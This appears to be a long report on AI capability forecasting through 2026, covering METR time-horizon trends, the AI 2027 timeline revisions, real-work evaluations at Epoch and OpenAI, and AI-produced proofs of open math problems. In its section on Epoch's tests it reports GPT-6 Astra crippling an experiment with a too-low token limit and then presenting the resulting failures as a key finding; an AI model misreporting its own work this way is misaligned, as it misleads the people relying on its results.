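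Kwa and colleagues noted that progress might have sped up since 2024, and some forecasters expected a sharp jump. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen good arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon was barely a quarter of that. He estimated that horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024, so progress was faster but had not jumped.

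In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and the estimated doubling times changed.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Some of the apparent acceleration came from a change in the set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. This makes the trend from older to newer models steeper, even though the models are the same. The new set also had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimated times for the others.

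### Ajeya Cotra's prediction for 2026

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had built the biological anchors model and later joined METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. The leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours by December. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because recent progress might be faster than that trend. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours.

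Cotra's forecast looked too low within weeks. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so reaching her median of 24 hours would take only one doubling in ten months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published in March, she wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours by then. Going from 12 hours to 100 takes about three doublings in ten months, or one about every 100 days.

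She did not rely much on the 12-hour figure, which had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the test had few tasks hard enough to show the limit of the model's ability. The test included 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, and four of them reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a compiler from very precise instructions, work that would take a person weeks or months.

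By May METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with its current tasks.

### METR's update of November 2026

METR released a new version on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take people about one working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

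METR first published a doubling time of seven months, although some news reports gave the original figure as four months. The new figure is about 110 days, between January's estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The update suggests that the fast trend has continued, but it is not clear evidence of further acceleration. At the new rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the rate published in 2025.

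The full title of the update adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is cost. To time five people on each of 100 week-long tasks, METR would have to pay for 20,000 hours of skilled work, about ten years of one person's time. It therefore has to estimate many of the longest times, and errors in those estimates affect the results for the models that forecasters care about most.

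Models did worse when the work needed judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, a job its own researchers do. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

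AI models are also improving at test design. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can pass METR's bar without being worth using. Two grades a year apart are too few to fit a trend, and Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

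### From 12 hours to a working month

A forecaster can turn the trend into a date by counting doublings. A working month is about 167 hours. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 / 12) = 3.8

At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach month-long tasks in 14 months, in April 2027. At seven months per doubling, it would take 27 months, until May 2028. The report that models could complete tasks of 40 hours, a working week, by autumn 2026 fits the faster rate better. That rate implied they would reach 40 hours in August 2026, while the slower rate implied February 2027.

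The starting point matters about as much as the rate. The middle row below uses the estimate for Opus 4.6, and the other two use the ends of its confidence interval.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | Wait at the fast rate | Wait at the slow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 14 months | 27 months |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |

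All of these dates are for 50% success. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times as long as its 80% horizon. If that ratio stays the same, 80% success on month-long tasks comes 2.5 doublings after 50% success, which is nine months later at the fast rate or 17 at the slow one.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less certain. METR averages only successful human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Because such an error shifts every model on the chart together, an error of that size would change a forecast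 date by just over four months at the fast rate.

An error that grows with task length would be worse. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, it would underestimate how long those tasks take, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Another problem with forecasts based on doublings is that they treat each doubling as an equal step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that task length predicts fairly well how hard METR's tasks are for AI, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. A doubling in that range is therefore not the same gain in ability as a doubling elsewhere, and there are too few long tasks to know whether there is another kink between a week and a month. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economic analysis of coding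 agents, extends the trend to tasks that take a working month or a working year, but leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours. Its dates assume that the trend continues, and it does not present them as forecasts of when AI will replace software products.

### AI 2027 and its forecasting model

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about a fictional American AI company, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. By March 2027 in the story, the company has a superhuman coder, an AI that does all the programming in AI research faster and more cheaply than the best engineers. The coder speeds up research, which produces a superhuman AI researcher by August and superintelligence by the end of the year. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were later,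 and Kokotajlo's for AGI was 2028.

One of the forecasting methods behind the story extended METR's trend. It started from the best model's 80% horizon at the time, about 15 minutes, and estimated how long the horizon would take to reach the length needed for a superhuman coder. The forecasters gave substantial weight to growth faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. They also assumed that AI would speed up AI research along the way.

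In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published the most detailed technical criticism of the model. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, the waits are 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on. Even infinitely many of them add up to only

4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in August 2028, whatever its starting length. If the target is 2,000 hours, or one working year, the model reaches it in 30 months from a starting horizon of 15 minutes, and in 35 months from one of 15 seconds, which is 60 times shorter. With a constant doubling time, the shorter start would add two years instead of five months. Titotal objected that the date came mostly from the assumed shape of the curve, which neither past data nor a good argument supported, and that a curve in the forecast's published graph did not match the one in its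 model.

Lifland accepted some criticisms and corrected the model, but he and his co-authors still defended faster-than-exponential growth. An AI that could do everything people do, however long it took them, would have an infinite horizon by definition. If such an AI is possible, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. The argument is sound, but it does not show that such growth had begun in 2025 or that 10% was the right figure.

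AI progress in 2025 fell short of the fastest version of the forecast. A commenter in tdo's thread noted that the faster-than-exponential line in the *AI 2027* graph reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August, and the best models reached about an hour in December.

### How the authors revised their dates

A new model replaced the earlier one at the end of December 2025. It gave later dates, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before it could fully automate coding. It also used a new milestone, the automated coder, which a company has when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

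| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the turn of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | Not given |

Press reports of the first revision often mixed up the milestones. *The Guardian* gave 2034 as the authors' new date for superintelligence, while the headline of Voss's article gave the same year for AGI.

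In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecasts to earlier dates, for reasons given in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They had switched to METR's new set of tasks and added results for newer models, including Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Opus 4.6 and lowered the 80% horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. Their medians for AGI, which they define as AI that can match the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work, moved about a year and a half earlier.

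These reasons overlap, since most of them rest on METR's data and part of the faster trend came from the change of tasks. The authors also cited evidence from outside METR, including that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. The authors estimated that real events were moving about 65% as fast as those in *AI 2027*. The story takes 23 months to reach its superhuman coder, so at that speed a real one would take about 35 months and arrive in March 2028.

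METR's trend alone would give a later date for the automated coder than Kokotajlo's forecast. If the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was shorter than its 50% horizon by the same factor as GPT-5's, it was about 2.2 hours. Reaching 2,000 hours would take 9.8 doublings, or 39 months at four months each, which gives May 2029. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, so he must have expected each doubling to take less time than the last. Someone who accepts all of METR's measurements but expects the doubling time to stay constant would put the automated coder about a year later than he did.

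On 16 August Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, according to a later post that links to his forecast (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). That is a harder milestone than the automated coder in his April forecast, so comparing the two figures does not show how far he had moved. On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues shortened their forecasts again and said the milestone would probably arrive in 2027.

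### From task length to general ability

METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any eight-hour job. The people it times start each task with no background knowledge, like a new employee or a freelancer. An engineer who knows the project might do in one hour what takes a newcomer eight, so the horizon overstates how much of that engineer's day an AI can replace. Most of the tasks are also cleaner than real work, with clear instructions and an answer that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports much shorter horizons on work inside OpenAI and Google.

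The horizon also depends on the field. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in one field is a hundredth of its horizon in software and both double at the same rate, the weaker field is 6.6 doublings behind, which is two years at the fast rate or about four at the slow one. A forecaster who trusts the parallel trends should therefore expect other fields to follow software within a few years.

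But nobody has shown that the trends will stay parallel. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have focused on both fields, which suit reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found no similar acceleration on another test, in which models solve unusual machine learning problems without outside tools, but there was too little early data to rule one out. If progress is slower where answers are hard to check, the gap between software and other fields will widen and the delay will grow.

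METR's evaluations of individual models show the same unevenness within AI research. In June METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, and the tasks were too easy to show the limit of its ability. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

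Cotra's March essay suggests that task length might matter less as horizons grow, because longer projects are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, since each step depends on the last, but a month-long project usually splits into parts, and a year-long one almost always does. A test of 100 half-minute sums takes a child 50 minutes but is no harder than a single sum. If most long projects can be broken into shorter tasks in this way, an AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some copies planning and assigning the work and others doing it. Going from two weeks to a year would then be much easier than one would expect from the four or five doublings it requires.

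She doubted that this would fully work, because people on a project also rely on a shared sense of its purpose that a list of tasks can't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that workers don't need that sense might take two months. A colleague at METR suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, so that easily divided projects would no longer count as long, but a year spent on one hard conjecture would still count as a year.

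Planning a project and deciding what counts as success are also the kinds of work models did worst on in METR's newest tests. If models improve at these skills as fast as they have at programming, Cotra's argument suggests that progress will be faster than the trend in task length implies. If they improve slowly, a model might complete month-long software tasks in 2027 but still need people to choose which tasks are worth doing.

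Almost all of METR's tasks involve computing, so an AI that could complete such tasks at any length would still meet few of the definitions of human-level AI. The tasks are much closer to the work of an automated coder or a superhuman AI researcher, which is why *AI 2027* describes a path to superintelligence through AI research. Its dates for the stages after those depend on how much automated researchers would speed up progress, which cannot be estimated from task lengths alone.

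## 2025 to 2026: how AI performs on real work

Much paid work is messier than METR's tasks, so several groups have given AI systems real jobs and had people judge the results.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and the median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours. Each agent received the client's instructions and files. Its score was the share of projects on which people judged its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

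In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5% and GPT-5 scored 1.7%. The judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the failures and incomplete work in 35.7%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21%.

A score of 41.3% does not mean that AI could take over that share of freelance work, because the index leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and all physical work, where LeCun's doubts about robots apply. A client also cannot tell in advance which projects the agent will get right. But anyone who concluded from the 2025 score that agents were decades away from doing such work was proved wrong within 13 months.

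### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over his own tasks to AI. It failed all of them, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) extended the test to other regular work at Epoch, such as designing graphics and planning research. They graded the results against the requirements Epoch's employees have to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task.

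In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. If an employee had submitted any of the work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision. In one task, Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information, while an Epoch designer produced a simple chart.

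Epoch tested six models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which suggests that they could not reliably check their own. Kinniment and colleagues found a similar weakness on tasks that need judgement.

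No model met the standard on any task, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Before the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, the remaining tasks will always make AI look unready. The average score is a better guide to progress, though the last few requirements may be much harder to meet than the first.

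The choice of tasks also affects which model looks best. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, including chip design, finance and law. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they considered it bad at software engineering.

### Task length inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe much more real work than outside testers can, because their own researchers use agents all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes how the company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need and left out those with unclear results. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks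 of four to eight hours.

In November OpenAI published estimates of how often coding agents succeeded without human help. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated time for a person | Success without help, March 2026 | Success without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

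OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed the tasks they gave the agents, so the increase does not measure ability alone. If researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, these figures understate the progress. Success rates ranged from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

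OpenAI had announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement is compatible with the low success rates, because the definition allows human help and sets no minimum rate.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly found that AI had automated some parts of AI research at the company, but that people were still involved and the whole process had not sped up significantly.

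### Ramez Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, compared the company data with what benchmarks would predict. He used a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number, to estimate its 80% time horizon on METR's tasks. Naam found that this estimate was 33 times as long as the 80% horizon in OpenAI's own data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the horizons by more, with factors of 111 and 114.

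He also calculated larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, from an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. Those ratios imply that the real horizons were only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The larger ratios are less informative than 33 and 41, because a company's researchers may not have been using the best model available. The 26.7-hour estimate is also well above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements.

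The OpenAI percentages in the table above allow a rough check of Naam's 12 minutes. Two success rates are enough to fix METR's curve. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two groups gives these horizons:

| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Naam's figure is therefore plausible. But the 80% horizons in this check are extrapolations from tasks that take hours to tasks that take minutes, so a small error in either success rate would change them a lot.

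The check also shows that the result depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success rate. Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. In the table, the 80% horizon barely grows, but the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, faster than METR's original trend. The agents became able to do longer tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. The 80% horizon is more relevant to a company that wants to stop checking an agent's work, though even an 80% success rate is probably too low for that.

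### Replies to Naam

Naam lists three objections from critics, one of which is that the Epoch index may be the wrong starting point. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra scores 166 overall but 164 on software, which makes up most of METR's tasks. The overall score therefore exaggerates Astra's horizon, but not by much. If the index rises by about 15 points a year, two points equal less than two months of progress. At METR's fast rate, that much progress lengthens the horizon by a factor of about 1.4.

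Even if Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google, its lead cannot explain the factor of 33, which compares OpenAI's real results with the benchmark estimate for the same model. Anthropic's models did score higher on the Remote Labor Index and in Epoch's November test.

The third objection is that some of the tasks researchers hand over are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the success rates on the rest would be 57.5% and 43.75%, and the 80% horizon in the check would rise from 16 to 44 minutes. This substantial correction would still leave most of the gap.

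A bigger problem is that the two horizons may be based on different measures of human time. METR times people who are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix a few problems in METR's own code. OpenAI sorts its tasks by "the estimated time a human would take", and that human could be one of its own researchers, who already knows the code. If so, adjusting for the difference shrinks the factor of 33 to between about 2 and 7.

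Other evidence suggests that part of the gap is real. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's tasks of 1.5 to 3.5 hours are mostly computer security contests and machine learning engineering, which test skills that OpenAI has openly targeted. Developers can easily train models on similar problems, so a model may do better on METR's tasks than on work of the same length that it has practised less.

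The Remote Labor Index gives another rough comparison. Its projects have a median length of 11.5 hours, and the success rate is 41.3%. If success falls with task length as steeply as METR found for GPT-5, this implies a 50% horizon of about seven hours, a fifth or a sixth of the working-week horizon reported for the best models on METR's newest tasks. Naam is right that benchmark horizons overstate the length of the jobs people can hand to an AI and leave alone, but a factor of 33 probably exaggerates the difference in ability.

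### Why economic effects can lag behind ability

Hong and colleagues note that AI keeps passing new tests while its economic effects grow more slowly. OpenAI similarly wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that people had discussed the Turing test as a milestone for decades, but when AI passed it, "not much about the world changed".

Early employment data were mixed. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official records and found that chatbots had not changed average earnings or hours by more than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their working time. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), found a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Both studies cover a period before agents could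 do much work by themselves.

Small effects are compatible with high ability, partly because someone has to check the work. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, and checking an AI's attempt takes two. If the attempt is good enough with probability p and otherwise useless, the expected time is

2 + 10 × (1 − p) hours

In this example, using the AI at its October 2025 success rate of 2.5% takes 11.75 hours on average, longer than doing the work without it. The AI saves time only when its success rate exceeds 20%. At 41.3%, about sixteen times the October 2025 rate, the expected time is 7.9 hours, a saving of about a fifth.

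Most jobs also include tasks that AI does badly. If AI makes half of a job ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, work that took 100 hours still takes 55. If such jobs make up a tenth of all working hours, and a fifth of employers use AI this way, total working time across the economy falls by only 0.9%.

In both examples, the effects stay small while people have to check the work and do the rest of the job, and become much larger once they don't. Weak economic effects so far are therefore likely whether AI will surpass people in three years or in thirty, so they should barely change a forecast of when it will. They are stronger evidence against the claim that existing models can replace most office workers.

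### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI's economic effects to remain gradual even if its abilities keep improving quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argue that even when methods improve quickly, it still takes time to turn them into useful products and for people and organizations to adopt those products.

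Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners rearranged their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to require similar changes. They also expect it to spread slowly in areas such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous and a hospital may discover a tool's faults only by using it.

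They also doubt that AI can greatly surpass people at everything. In their view, even a perfect forecaster could not predict an election much better than the best human forecasters, because so much depends on chance. If they are right, AI could never fully meet the usual definition of superintelligence. It could still far surpass people in mathematics, science and engineering, where results depend less on chance.

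In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) counts Narayanan among several "responsible" skeptics, who accept that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do whatever people do. Williams is broadly sympathetic to them. In his account, their opponents predict that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. Because such a large and sudden change would be unprecedented, he sees reason to doubt it before looking at the details.

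But Williams argues that even the strongest skeptical arguments show only that these predictions are wrong about speed and scale. AI might improve itself more slowly, superintelligence might be more uneven, and the world might change more gradually, but all three developments would still happen. He adds that none of the arguments is decisive, so the skeptics must take the faster scenario seriously too.

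His distinction clarifies the debate but does not settle when superintelligence might arrive. Two people can agree that AI is heading toward superintelligence while one expects it in 2029 and the other in 2090.

### The reply from those who expect fast change

In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and his colleagues on *AI 2027* replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people were already adopting AI much faster than earlier technologies. They added that many workers, including doctors, had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to change. The comparison with electricity is also weak because an AI that matched a skilled office worker could help reorganize the office, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory.

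More importantly, an intelligence explosion does not require the whole economy to adopt AI. It only requires a few companies to use AI in their own research, where the users are experts and no hospital or regulator has to approve each step. OpenAI's September data show how quickly this can happen. Before June 2026, agents in its research organization ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 working days for every day of human work.

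More running time does not necessarily mean more useful output, however. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects those tasks and computing power to become the main limits on progress. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption in hospitals and factories barely applies inside an AI company, but automating only part of the work still limits how much faster it gets done. If agents did half of the research work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, research would only be twice as fast.

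## September to November 2026: proofs of famous open problems and the theorists who revised

Between September and November 2026, AI systems settled several questions that mathematicians and computer scientists had worked on for decades. Mathematics differs from the office work Epoch AI tested because a program can check every step of a proof. The results changed some theorists' minds about AI in general.

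### How a Lean proof settles correctness

A Lean file contains a statement, definitions of the terms in it, and a proof. Each step of the proof must follow from earlier steps or from a few basic axioms by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and whether or not anyone understands it. Readers can therefore know that a theorem is true without reading 17 million lines, as long as they trust the statement, the axioms and the kernel.

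The statement is the part that most needs a human reader. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so stating the theorem for "natural numbers" makes it false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, and Lean would never accept a proof of it. The more dangerous mistake is a statement that is true but easier to prove than the intended one.

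Some statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions, which could contain many such mistakes. They are less likely in the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how people wrote that statement for Lean's main mathematics library. They wrote it more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

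The kernel can have bugs too. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that past bugs allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Checkers guard against this by running a proof through several kernels written by different people. As of 20 November, Aaronson knew of no AI result with a Lean certificate that had needed a retraction, although several results without a certificate had needed one.

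### Navier–Stokes, 8 September

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's laws of motion to fluids such as air and water. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a singularity. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) presents a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms and spirals inward, spinning faster and faster, while the total energy stays finite.

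The official problem lists four statements and asks for a proof of any one. OpenAI proved the two that allow an outside force. Aaronson points out in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that nobody knows yet whether a singularity can form without such a force.

OpenAI began working on all the open Millennium problems on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of them. It assigned groups of agents running an unreleased model to the problems. After nearly 100 agents settled a related question about frictionless fluids in about 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the work began. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

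If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked a total of 100 years. They sent each other 2.7 million messages. This supports Cotra's suggestion that copies of a model could finish a very long project by dividing it up, at least in mathematics.

The basic strategy came from people. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked out how to build a singularity from an infinite sequence of layers, each a smooth solution. But the official problem requires a smooth force, and the force needed to drive all the layers together was not smooth. The AI systems found a way to make it smooth. OpenAI's staff also told each group which of the four statements to try, and passed useful ideas between groups.

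Two other mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had used the same strategy in August to prove a result about frictionless fluids. They had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI says its researchers and agents never saw the work, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the work helped improve its models. If that data did help, the agents' proof is weaker evidence of what they could have found by themselves.

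Accounts also differ on how far anyone has checked the proof, partly because the first reports appeared before OpenAI posted its Lean files, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* explains. Another reason is that OpenAI published two proofs, one in Lean and one in a 166-page paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two proofs do not match. For example, one estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result requires five.

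They also gave Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the same argument in Lean. Astra fixed the mistake and returned a correct proof, so a valid Lean proof does not show that the written argument behind it was sound. Bastounis and colleagues accept that OpenAI's Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but people still have to check the argument in the paper.

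### October: Unique Games and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns problems for which finding the best answer takes too long, so people settle for a good one. One example is dividing players into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite sides. A fast algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that no fast algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Whether that is true is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

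The proof came with a Lean version. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. If that is right, the proof does more than recombine known methods.

OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers that month, 290 of them with Lean code. Three papers, all without Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error. Xena counts about 38 papers whose Lean code does not state the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but readers still have to check what the code proves.

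On 26 October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether a set of yes-or-no variables can satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination takes twice as long for each added variable. Researchers had reduced that factor from 2 to about 1.3, and the hypothesis was that no algorithm could bring it arbitrarily close to 1, but OpenAI's new algorithm does. The result does not settle P versus NP, because the running time may still grow too fast for 3-SAT to count as easy.

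OpenAI supplied a Lean proof, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation of the hypothesis and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. AI had overturned a working assumption that theorists had used for years to argue that other problems are hard.

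### The Riemann hypothesis, 20 November

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how closely the number of primes up to n follows a simple estimate, in which each whole number x has a 1 in ln(x) chance of being prime. There are about 279 trillion primes below 10¹⁶, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 150 million.

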